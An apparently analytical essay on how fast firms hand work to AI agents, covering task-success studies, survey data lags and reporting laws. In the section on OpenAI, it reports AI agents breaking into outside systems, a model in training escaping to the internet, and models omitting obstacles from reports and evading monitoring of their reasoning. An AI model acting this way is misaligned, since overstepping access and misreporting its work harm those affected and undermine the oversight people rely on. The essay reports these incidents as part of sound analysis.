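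The study began with the 18,786 tasks in O*NET. GPT-4 picked the 11,768 on which AI might save at least a tenth of the time, and the results so far cover 6,648 of these. GPT-5 wrote realistic examples of each task that included all the information needed. The researchers then collected answers of up to 700 words from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025.

People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated five answers to the same example, without being told that AI had written them. A score of 7 out of 9 meant a manager would accept the answer without edits, 8 meant it matched an average worker's, and 9 meant it was better. The team discarded and replaced about 43 percent of the data it first collected, for reasons such as failed attention checks. The final dataset had 60,845 ratings.

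Across all the models, 60 percent of answers were usable without edits, 50 percent were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27 percent were better. The share of usable answers ranged from 50 percent in legal work to 69 percent in installation and repair, where the study covered only the written part of the job. It was 64 percent in office and administrative work, which includes most of what an accounts clerk does.

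Longer tasks turned out to be only slightly harder. Mertens and colleagues also analysed METR's data with the same method, which allows a comparison:

| | METR's tasks | The MIT study |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of work | Mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity | Text-based tasks from nearly all occupations |
| Who or what judges success | Mostly automatic checks | Experienced workers |
| Success rate on a task ten times as long, starting from 60% | About 34% | About 53% |
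| Time for the feasible task length to double | About 4 months | 2.7 months |

Newer models did better than older ones by about the same amount at every task length, and the improvement was fairly quick. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models went from 60 percent to just over 70 percent on tasks that take a person an hour and a half.

The doubling time of 2.7 months makes progress look faster than it is. When success hardly depends on task length, a small improvement is enough to reach a given success rate on much longer tasks. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to track the success rate itself, which rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

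High reliability is far off at that pace. Throughout the period, the models reached 80 percent only on tasks of up to about five minutes. If the trend continues, most tasks in the study would reach 88 to 97 percent by 2030, and near-perfect results at the quality of an average worker might come by 2035. The team considers this an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow.

If the trend for the hour-and-a-half task continues, it would reach 95 percent in about 2031 and 99 percent in about 2036. Going from 50 to 99 percent would take roughly 13 years, compared with two and a half in the example based on a METR-style curve. So for a firm that needs very reliable AI, the shape of the curve for its own work matters much more than whether the doubling time is three or four months.

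The newest model in the MIT study dates from August 2025, and the models answered in text without opening files or using other software. The study also gave them all the information they needed, which firms often can't do. Mertens told Murray, in *How will AI automation hit*, that the success rates don't mean firms can or should automate the same share of tasks today.

The smooth rise in average performance could also hide jumps in individual tasks. Each example received answers from only five of the 41 models, so the study couldn't follow one task through every generation. If ten tasks each go from failure to success on a different date, their average rises smoothly. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on a third of tasks and always failed on another third, which suggests that some tasks do jump this way. The MIT data are better evidence against a simultaneous jump in all tasks of the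 same length.

This further weakens the timing test for the capability-threshold account. A rise of ten points in 15 months, spread over five model releases, averages two points per release. At each release, only the functions already close to a firm's threshold would cross it, so total use could grow smoothly even if every firm was waiting for models to become reliable enough. The smooth growth of Claude Code's longest turns across model releases is therefore even weaker evidence against the account than it first appears.

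### The deployment gap

Growth in METR's horizon isn't directly comparable with growth in the share of American firms using AI, because the share can't exceed 100 percent and the horizon has no such limit. People often compare the two to illustrate the gap between what AI can do in tests and what firms let it do. The horizon grows eightfold in a year, while the share took about 18 months to double on the old Census measure.

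Percentage points give a fairer comparison. The success rate in the MIT study rose by 8 to 10 points a year, while the old Census measure rose by about 3. Capability was still growing faster, though the success rate is a share of answers and the Census measure is a share of firms.

For a single function, the gap is easier to define. Suppose a firm tests its agent on 1,000 old invoices and the agent handles 960 correctly. The firm currently lets it pay 300 in every 1,000 without review, so the gap appears to be 66 percentage points. The firm can't safely close all of it, because nobody knows in advance which 40 invoices the agent will get wrong. If the firm can identify 700 simple invoices on which the agent made no mistakes, it could safely close 40 points of the gap today.

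If firms still haven't handed work over years after AI became capable of doing it, that is a problem for the threshold account, which implies they should have done so by then. A defender can reply that real work requires more reliability than tests do. This is a good reply, because going from 50 to 99 percent reliability could take a long time. But it can excuse any delay if the defender raises the required reliability each time AI improves.

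An analyst can prevent this by setting the threshold beforehand. If a check costs $3 and a wrong payment costs $60 on average, the invoice formula implies that a firm should stop checking some invoices once the error rate falls below 5 percent. At 2 percent, with errors spreading as in the earlier example, it should leave half of them unchecked. If its clerks still check every invoice a year after the agent's error rate on the firm's own bills fell to 2 percent, either something other than reliability is delaying the handover or a wrong payment costs the firm far more than $60.

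Mertens and colleagues mention other reasons for a gap, including scattered information, regulation, and the cost of fitting AI into a firm's systems, which may burden small firms most. A broader threshold account can explain a gap caused by scattered information, because an agent that can't find an order can't reliably match it to a bill, but it can't easily explain one caused by a legal ban or a manager's refusal.

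The length of the delay would also be informative. Firms that do the same work with the same error rates and costs should hand it over to AI at about the same time if reliability sets the pace. If some take a month and others five years, their managers, markets or regulators must explain the difference.

### Isolating the effect of rivals

Rivals all get a new model at once, so to test whether a firm hands over operations because a rival did, researchers need a change in that rival's use of AI that has nothing to do with the firm they are studying.

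Researchers could create one with a company that sells invoice agents. Suppose 200 similar towns each have several kitchen equipment wholesalers. In 100 of the towns, chosen at random, the company installs an agent for one wholesaler for free. The researchers then watch the other wholesalers, who can all buy the agent at the usual price. After a year, those in the chosen towns leave 34 percent of their invoices unchecked, compared with 24 percent elsewhere.

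The difference of ten points would show that a neighbour's handover matters, but perhaps only because the neighbour proved that the agent works. The researchers could therefore add wholesalers in other regions to the study, choosing members of the same trade association as the firm with the free agent. These wholesalers hear how the agent performed but don't compete for the firm's customers. If they leave 28 percent of invoices unchecked, learning explains about four of the ten points, and competition probably explains most of the other six. Records of prices and lost orders would help confirm this, because the wholesalers that lost the most business should have handed over first.

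Without an experiment, researchers could look for events that change competition while the available models stay the same. If one of two wholesalers in a town closes, the competitive account predicts that the other will hand over its work more slowly than similar firms elsewhere. Mergers are less useful because they often bring new managers and new software too. Closures caused by warehouse fires would be ideal, but there will be few of them.

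Anthropic's staggered change of default in Claude Code allows a similar comparison among software companies. For about a month, auto mode was the default on Team plans but not yet on Enterprise plans, and some Enterprise customers were competing with companies whose programmers had mostly stopped approving each action. If these customers turned on auto mode early more often than Enterprise customers without such rivals, that would support the view that competition drives handovers. Finding no difference would be only weak evidence against it, because a month is a short time for rivals to have any effect.

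### When OpenAI stopped

Deliberate decisions are easiest to date when a company announces them. OpenAI made several such announcements after July 2026, when agents it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the immediate response. The company stopped using its most advanced models in research systems wherever they could run code or reach the internet, then let each kind of work resume once it met stricter security rules. It also paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, of its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published the post.

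On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says the company restarted on 1 October, after teams of agents had tried to break out of the new defences and OpenAI had fixed the flaws they found.

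OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been expected in October, according to Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026). OpenAI said the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The company released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November, days before its rival Anthropic went public.

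The three accounts predict different kinds of reversal after an incident, and OpenAI's response partly fits each. The September halt covered evaluation as well as training, and that breadth fits deliberate choice. The halt was also short, as the competitive account predicts. Work resumed once the safeguards passed tests, which resembles a reliability threshold, except that OpenAI chose the tests and decided when the safeguards had passed.

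The delays were small compared with the pace of AI progress. Customers who would have received GPT-6.1 Astra in October got its successor 17 to 47 days later. The two training pauses add up to 25 days, although they covered different work. If OpenAI paused for 25 days every year and made no progress on those days, a four-month doubling time would lengthen to about 4.3 months.

The lasting changes may matter more than the pauses, because a firm that keeps burdensome safety measures for months despite a strong rival is better evidence of deliberate choice than one that stops for 11 days. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. It estimated in August that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used by the work being monitored. On a fixed computing budget, that leaves about 17 percent less for the work itself. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI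 risk* (2026) says the company's new safety requirements slow its releases.

It is less clear whether the delay produced a safer model. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety report, which found that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. GPT-6.2 was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning. These comparisons are with the earlier release, so GPT-6.2 could still be an improvement on the shelved model. An outsider can't easily tell whether OpenAI waited until it had solved the problem or until waiting became too expensive.

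### A pause that depends on the lead

Anthropic had addressed this conflict in its rules before the summer's incidents. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles the risks of more capable models, the company had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that promise in February 2026, and under the new version it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

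This is close to a written statement of the competitive account. A company with a three-month lead can pause for two weeks and still be ahead, but not for six months. If competition limits restraint, pauses should be shorter than the company's lead, however serious the problem. Some pauses should continue after a rival has caught up if companies' choices override competition.

Anthropic held back several times after the change. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that in August it halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that it also improved security by delaying an early stage of training for a recent model. A spokesperson told her the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us".

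That statement goes further than the February policy, but the known pauses don't show whether Anthropic would act on it. They were temporary and limited to particular kinds of work, so Anthropic could have made them under either rule. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), neither company has announced a general halt to releases.

More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates spoke to Mills. Many employees no longer believe the most powerful unreleased models can be released safely, and some want the companies to stop training new ones. Others fear executives will choose profits over safety. These sources had a reason to speak to a journalist, so they may be more worried than their colleagues.

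OpenAI's chief scientist wants to remove the conflict by having developers slow down together. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published internal figures on how well OpenAI's models predict text, a basic measure of progress in training. He acknowledged that publishing them helps competitors but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* quotes his proposal that developers commit to common limits that they won't cross until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

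If two companies both stop for six months, neither loses its place to the other, so long pauses do much less competitive harm under a common limit. The proposal is therefore a deliberate attempt to slow AI down by someone who takes competition seriously. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* questions whether Anthropic, now answerable to public shareholders, and developers of freely downloadable models would accept it. Their response would be more informative than any pause so far. Choice would be setting the pace if every leading developer kept to a limit for a year, and competition would be setting it if one left because it was falling behind.

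Evidence up to late November shows that AI developers can choose to delay training and releases by weeks, despite real sacrifices and heavy competition, but not that any of them would accept falling behind.

### How far AI developers resemble other firms

OpenAI held back a product it sells, whereas a wholesaler deciding whether to let an agent pay its bills is choosing whether to use one. OpenAI was also raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg, and can afford to spend heavily on monitoring. A wholesaler with thin profit margins may not be able to, so competition could limit its choices more.

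The incidents also gave OpenAI unusually strong reasons to act. It has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times, and outsiders were watching its response. The wholesaler's mistakes would mostly be small and private. The wholesaler might react just as quickly to a large fraud, but it would have less reason to worry about a slow loss of skill among its clerks.

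A developer can keep using a model that it withholds from customers. Mills reports a debate about reserving the most advanced models for internal use by their developers. Under such a policy, handovers could speed up at AI developers while slowing down at other firms for lack of better models. Restraint in releasing models is therefore weak evidence about how quickly developers are handing over their own work.

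The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra could still help explain when ordinary firms hand over work, because it moved a release date for reasons unrelated to their needs. If firms wait for more reliable models, those that use OpenAI's should have handed over less work than expected in October and caught up after 17 November. If they are responding to rivals, their handovers should have continued through the autumn. Firms that use Anthropic's models would provide a comparison, since the shelved release didn't affect them directly.

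The test would work only for tasks on which GPT-6.2 Astra is clearly better than GPT-6 Astra. The security incidents might also have made OpenAI's customers more cautious in October, which would look like waiting for a better model. A company whose invoicing software lets customers choose between the two providers could check, because its records would show whether customers had left OpenAI or kept checking their invoices until the new model arrived.

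## How soon the data arrives

A company that sells invoicing software could run that comparison on its own records within days. Everyone else has to wait for published figures. The table shows the data lag for the main sources, measured from the end of the period described.

| Source | Period described | Published | Data lag | How often | Breaks and gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Economic Index | November 2025 | 15 January 2026 | About 2 months | Every few months | New classifier |
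| Same | 5–12 February 2026 | 24 March 2026 | 40 days | | New occupational codes |
| Same | April and May 2026 | 26 June 2026 | About 4 weeks | | Daily samples replace one-week samples |
| Census survey, main questions | Two weeks | Days after replies close | Under a month | Every two weeks | New wording in November 2025; six weeks missing just before it |
| Census survey, AI supplement | 17 November 2025 – 8 February 2026 | 23 April 2026 | 74 days | Twice so far, two years apart | More business functions covered |
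| Annual Business Survey | 2020–2022 | Autumn 2024 | About 2 years | AI questions in some years only | Some editions ask about related technologies instead |
| McKinsey's survey | May and June 2026 | August 2026 | About 2 months | Yearly | Mostly different respondents |
| Payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues | June 2026 | August 2026 | About 2 months | Irregular | More data and new processing |
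| METR's task horizons | A model tested in March 2026 | May 2026 | About 2 months | When METR tests a model | Unreliable above 16 hours |
| Anthropic's study of its staff | Up to August 2026 | 16 October 2026 | About 6 weeks | Once | Agent hours counted differently in March and August |

*Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (Goldschlag 2026) reviews the official American sources and shows that the more detailed ones are slower. The Annual Business Survey is a long questionnaire sent to at least 300,000 firms, but its AI data are about two years old when published. The 2025 edition of another annual survey will cover firms' spending on AI. In mid-2026, that survey's newest published data were from 2023, so at that pace the 2025 figures will not appear before the middle of 2027.

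The fortnightly Census survey is fast partly because the bureau does less processing of the answers. According to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), it leaves out replies that miss a Sunday night deadline and doesn't edit the rest. It planned to publish the round that closed on 5 October 2025 on 9 October. The federal shutdown delayed that release until 20 November and cancelled the next three rounds, which the bureau will not make up. The survey resumed with the new wording, so a six-week gap separates the old and new series.

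The survey's main questions cover only whether a firm uses AI or expects to. Only the supplement covers AI's effect on workers' tasks, which is a closer measure of a handover. If the bureau keeps to a two-year interval between supplements, a three-year handover could begin and end with only one supplement in between.

Data also gets older between updates. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's web page for the index still listed 26 June as its last update. The data in the June edition was four weeks old when published, and by then it was about five and a half months old.

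### What an old figure is worth

If a quantity doubles every *D* months and the latest figure is *L* months old, the true value today is

2^(*L*/*D*) × the figure

If a quantity doubles every four months, its current value is 1.4 times a figure that is two months old, twice one that is four months old and eight times one that is a year old. The next table applies the formula to quantities from earlier sections. For the three paths to 2030 modelled by Korinek and colleagues, it uses their projected growth, from mid-2026 to the start of 2028, in the share of task instances done with AI.

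| Quantity | Doubling time | Correction after 2 months | After 4 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's task horizon | 4 months | 1.41 | 2.00 | 8.00 |
| Task instances, extreme path | 7 months | 1.21 | 1.45 | 3.06 |
| Task instances, substantial path | 12 months | 1.12 | 1.26 | 2.01 |
| American firms using AI (18% to 22% in eight months) | 28 months | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.35 |
| Task instances, modest path | 35 months | 1.04 | 1.08 | 1.27 |

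Existing sources are therefore timely enough to track a slow handover. On the modest path, a figure two months old is only 4 percent too low, and two-year-old answers from the Annual Business Survey would still give a rough idea of current levels. If the handover doubled every four months, those answers would be too low by a factor of 64.

The formula can give impossible results for a share. If agents pay 20 percent of a firm's bills without sign-off, three doublings would give 160 percent. Doubling the odds instead of the share avoids this. A share of 20 percent means odds of 1 to 4, which become 2 to 1, or 67 percent, after three doublings.

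The correction uses a doubling time that also comes from old data, so it is least reliable when a handover speeds up. Suppose unsupervised payments have been doubling once a year and, just after the latest figure, start doubling every four months. Six months later, an analyst using the old rate multiplies that figure by 1.4, when the right factor is 2.8.

Using the doubling time of AI capability to project firms' use of AI would be a worse mistake. A task horizon that doubles every four months grows fourfold in eight months. Applying that growth to the 18 percent of American firms using AI would have given a forecast of 72 percent eight months later, but the survey found 22 percent. Use can also fall while capability rises, for example when a board bans agents after a fraud.

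### How long a change takes to show

A figure can be recent and still too noisy to reveal a change. The Census Bureau publishes its estimates with standard errors, which describe how much the estimates would vary from one random sample to another. The bureau calculates the standard error by dividing the sample into ten groups and recalculating the estimate ten times, leaving out a different group each time.

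For individual sectors, EIG puts the standard errors at about 1 to 3 percentage points. The national figure is more precise. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports about 117,000 responses over six rounds, or about 19,500 a round. In a simple random sample of that size, the standard error on a share of 20 percent would be √(0.2 × 0.8 / 19,500), or about 0.3 points. Weighting the answers usually adds some noise, so 0.4 points is a reasonable guess for the survey's standard error.

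At the recent pace, the share of firms using AI rises by about 0.23 points per two-week round. If growth doubled, it would rise by 0.46. To tell the two apart, an analyst can fit a straight line through *n* rounds. If each round has a standard error of σ, the standard error of the line's slope is

σ × √(12 / (*n*(*n*² − 1)))

An 80 percent chance of detecting the extra 0.23 points at the 95 percent confidence level requires a standard error below 0.082 points (0.23 / 2.8).

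| Estimate | Standard error per round | Rounds needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| National | 0.4 points | 7 | 14 weeks |
| Most precise sectors | 1 point | 13 | 6 months |
| Least precise sectors | 3 points | 26 | 1 year |

These are minimum delays, because they assume that the analyst knows the old growth rate exactly and that sampling error is the only noise in the series. A larger change would show sooner, and if growth quadrupled, four national rounds would be enough to detect it. Sampling error therefore causes less delay in a fast handover than in a slow one, although the figures also go out of date more quickly.

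Waiting for more survey rounds is standard practice. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) fitted a line through the survey's first twelve rounds because single rounds are noisy.

Commentators often draw conclusions sooner. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening*, published after the delayed release of 20 November 2025, called demand "surprisingly flimsy". It estimated that the employment-weighted share of Americans using AI at work had fallen by a percentage point to 11 percent, with a sharp fall at businesses with more than 250 employees.

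The data gave only weak support for that conclusion. Bonney and colleagues note that the survey doesn't sample large businesses at a higher rate than small ones, so few of its replies come from large businesses. Even if 1 reply in 100 came from a firm with at least 250 employees, each round would include only about 195 such firms, and the margin of error on a share of 37 percent would be nearly seven percentage points. The replies were also more than six weeks old when they were published. Under the new wording, AI use at larger firms rose during the following months.

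A survey can find no significant change in AI use even when use has changed. In May 2026 the Census Bureau reported that AI use in finance and insurance, at 33.9 percent, had not changed significantly since December. According to EIG, firms in that sector had expected a rise of about 3 points over six months. With a standard error of 2 points in each round, two rounds would have to differ by about 5.5 points for the change to be significant. AI use in finance may therefore have risen as much as firms expected without the survey detecting it.

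The bureau contacts each firm every 12 weeks for a year, so it could cut this noise without sending more questionnaires by comparing each firm's answer with its previous one. Suppose 10,000 firms reply twice, and in between 300 start using AI and 150 stop. The share using AI has risen by 1.5 points, with a standard error of about 0.2. Two separate samples of 10,000 firms would give a standard error of nearly 0.6. But firms willing to answer repeatedly may be unusual.

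Firms' plans can provide earlier warning. EIG found that the share of firms expecting to use AI within six months began to climb in August 2024, while actual use stayed on its old trend until it sped up at the beginning of 2025. That gave about half a year's notice, more than enough to offset the survey's lag. But managers can't plan to use a model they don't know about, so the warning would probably fail if a sudden jump in capability drove the handover.

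Some firms also don't know whether they use AI now. In the survey's first months, firms that couldn't say averaged 49 employees, compared with 34 for firms that did use it. At a large firm, the person who fills in the form may work in accounts and learn about another department's AI agents much later. Publication timetables don't include this delay.

### Records that never stop

Usage records could avoid most of these delays because providers already log every request. Starting with its June edition, Anthropic (2026) samples conversations from every day. On 14 April, the day before American tax returns were due, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on the average day in May, and they dropped sharply on 16 April. The one-week samples in earlier editions would have shown this only if the week happened to include those dates.

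The public learned about the April spike in late June, ten weeks later. Daily sampling helps a provider notice a change sooner, but outsiders gain little unless the provider also publishes more often. A monthly release of a few fixed counts would be enough for many purposes. To keep the series comparable, the provider could label one month's conversations with both the old and new classifiers whenever it changed methods, as Anthropic did in September 2025.

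Daily records would also improve the tests of why firms hand over work. Appel and colleagues sampled conversations in November 2025, just before Claude Opus 4.5 came out. Anthropic's next sample began on 5 February, three months after that release and in the same week Opus 4.6 came out. The two samples would look the same whether use jumped the day after Opus 4.5 appeared or grew steadily all winter.

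Exact dates matter more than quick publication for tests of this kind. Records from autumn 2026 could still show in 2028 whether firms had waited for GPT-6.2 Astra, but by then it might be too late for a government to use the answer.

Payroll companies process wages every week or two, so they could also publish quickly. ADP already releases a weekly estimate of private employment in the United States. A similar series for young workers in AI-exposed jobs could reduce the two-month lag to a few weeks. The government's monthly household survey is a poor substitute because, as Goldschlag points out, its roughly 65,000 households include too few of these workers, such as programmers aged 22 to 25.

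Even an instant payroll feed would miss the start of many handovers. If an accounts department loses 15 percent of its staff a year and replaces nobody, its headcount is down by only 4 percent three months after agents take over all its work. Approval logs would have shown the change on the first day.

### What the law makes companies report

Governments could make reporting by firms mandatory instead of voluntary. Several laws already require reporting related to AI. The main ones in California and New York apply to developers of the most powerful models, while other rules in New York, Illinois and the European Union apply to ordinary employers.

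| Rule | Who has to act | What they report or record | Does it cover delegation in ordinary firms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Developers of the most powerful models | Critical safety incidents, to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger; large developers also send summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments of their internal use of models, normally every three months | No |
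| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of such models | Safety incidents within 72 hours, and a published safety plan | No |
| New York's mass-layoff notices | Private employers with at least 50 full-time staff in the state | Planned mass layoffs, normally 90 days ahead; the form asks whether automation, including AI, is a reason | Only when it leads to large layoffs |
| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act | Employers that rely solely on AI analysis of video interviews to choose whom to meet in person | The race and ethnicity of applicants who were and weren't invited, and of those hired, once a year | Yes, for this one decision |
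| EU AI Act, powerful general-purpose models | Developers of models that pose systemic risk | Serious incidents, without undue delay | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Firms that use AI for purposes such as hiring or credit scoring | Serious incidents; they also keep the system's logs for at least six months | The logs could show it, but firms don't routinely file them |

California's summaries come closest to showing the handover at AI developers, because they cover how a company uses its own models. A developer that lets agents review other agents' work might have to discuss the danger of doing so. But the law requires assessments of catastrophic risk, not figures on the share of work or decisions that people no longer check. It also exempts the summaries from public records requests, so the state may learn of a change that researchers can't see.

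New York's layoff notices arrive about three months before the jobs disappear. However, they don't cover a firm that stops hiring without laying anyone off. They also rely on the employer to give the reason for the layoffs, and a chief executive who credits AI in a speech to investors may be more careful about doing so on a government form.

Illinois law comes closest to counting delegated decisions at ordinary firms, but the data take a long time to reach the public. Employers file by 31 December for the year ending in November, and the state reports on possible racial bias by the following July. A rejection in December 2025 could first appear in a state report in July 2027, 19 months later. The law is meant to detect discrimination, and it doesn't require employers to report how many decisions they still make without AI.

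The EU's rules for high-risk systems, which have yet to take effect, also require firms to assign human oversight to competent people. These rules normally wouldn't cover an agent that pays suppliers, because paying bills isn't on the list of high-risk uses. None of the rules in the table would require the kitchen equipment wholesaler to disclose that its agent pays 300 of 1,000 bills without sign-off.

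A narrow reporting duty could be useful, such as requiring firms above a certain size to report each month what share of their payments or refunds went through without sign-off. Illinois has shown that a legislature can write a reporting rule for a single kind of decision. Monthly totals would be much more useful for detecting a fast handover than a detailed annual return.

### Confidentiality, cost and gaming

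Detailed figures can expose individual firms. If a table covers only two wholesalers in a town, each can subtract its own number from the total and learn how far its rival has automated. The Census Bureau therefore withholds such figures, along with those too imprecise to publish. Goldschlag finds about 28 percent of the survey's state-level observations missing for these reasons. Comparing markets that have many rivals with markets that have few requires this kind of local detail, so the competitive account would be the hardest to test with public tables. Approved researchers could use the unpublished records instead, but they would have to wait longer.

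Reporting also takes firms time. When the bureau asked companies for contacts at their individual branches, they said that providing them would be burdensome and that they were unwilling to do so. About 16 percent of firms replied to the survey during its first AI supplement, and about 10 percent during the second. Longer questionnaires could lower the response rate further and make each round noisier. Automatic counts from approval logs would take firms less time once set up, but a small firm without a log would have to build one.

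Postponing the questions could also make the answers less reliable. Goldschlag warns that the longer a firm has used AI, the harder its managers find it to separate its effects from those of other changes they made along the way. A survey about the causes of a handover would therefore get its best answers during the handover. The bureau is considering new questions on AI's economic impact, according to Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026). These could fill part of this gap, but any change to the existing questions would risk another break in the series.

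Once a reported number has consequences, firms have a reason to game it. The wholesaler could have one clerk approve all 1,000 payments with a single click and report that none went out without sign-off. Under Illinois's rule, an employer could similarly have someone glance at the AI's ranking and then argue that it no longer relies on AI alone. Reports would be harder to game if they included how many planted errors the reviewers caught, as Apollo Research proposes for AI companies, but such tests take longer than counting approvals.

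Customers can't easily manipulate a provider's usage records, because the records don't rely on customers' answers to questions. But the provider chooses what to publish and when. Statistical agencies deal with this problem by announcing release dates in advance and keeping to them whatever the figures show, and an AI provider could do the same.
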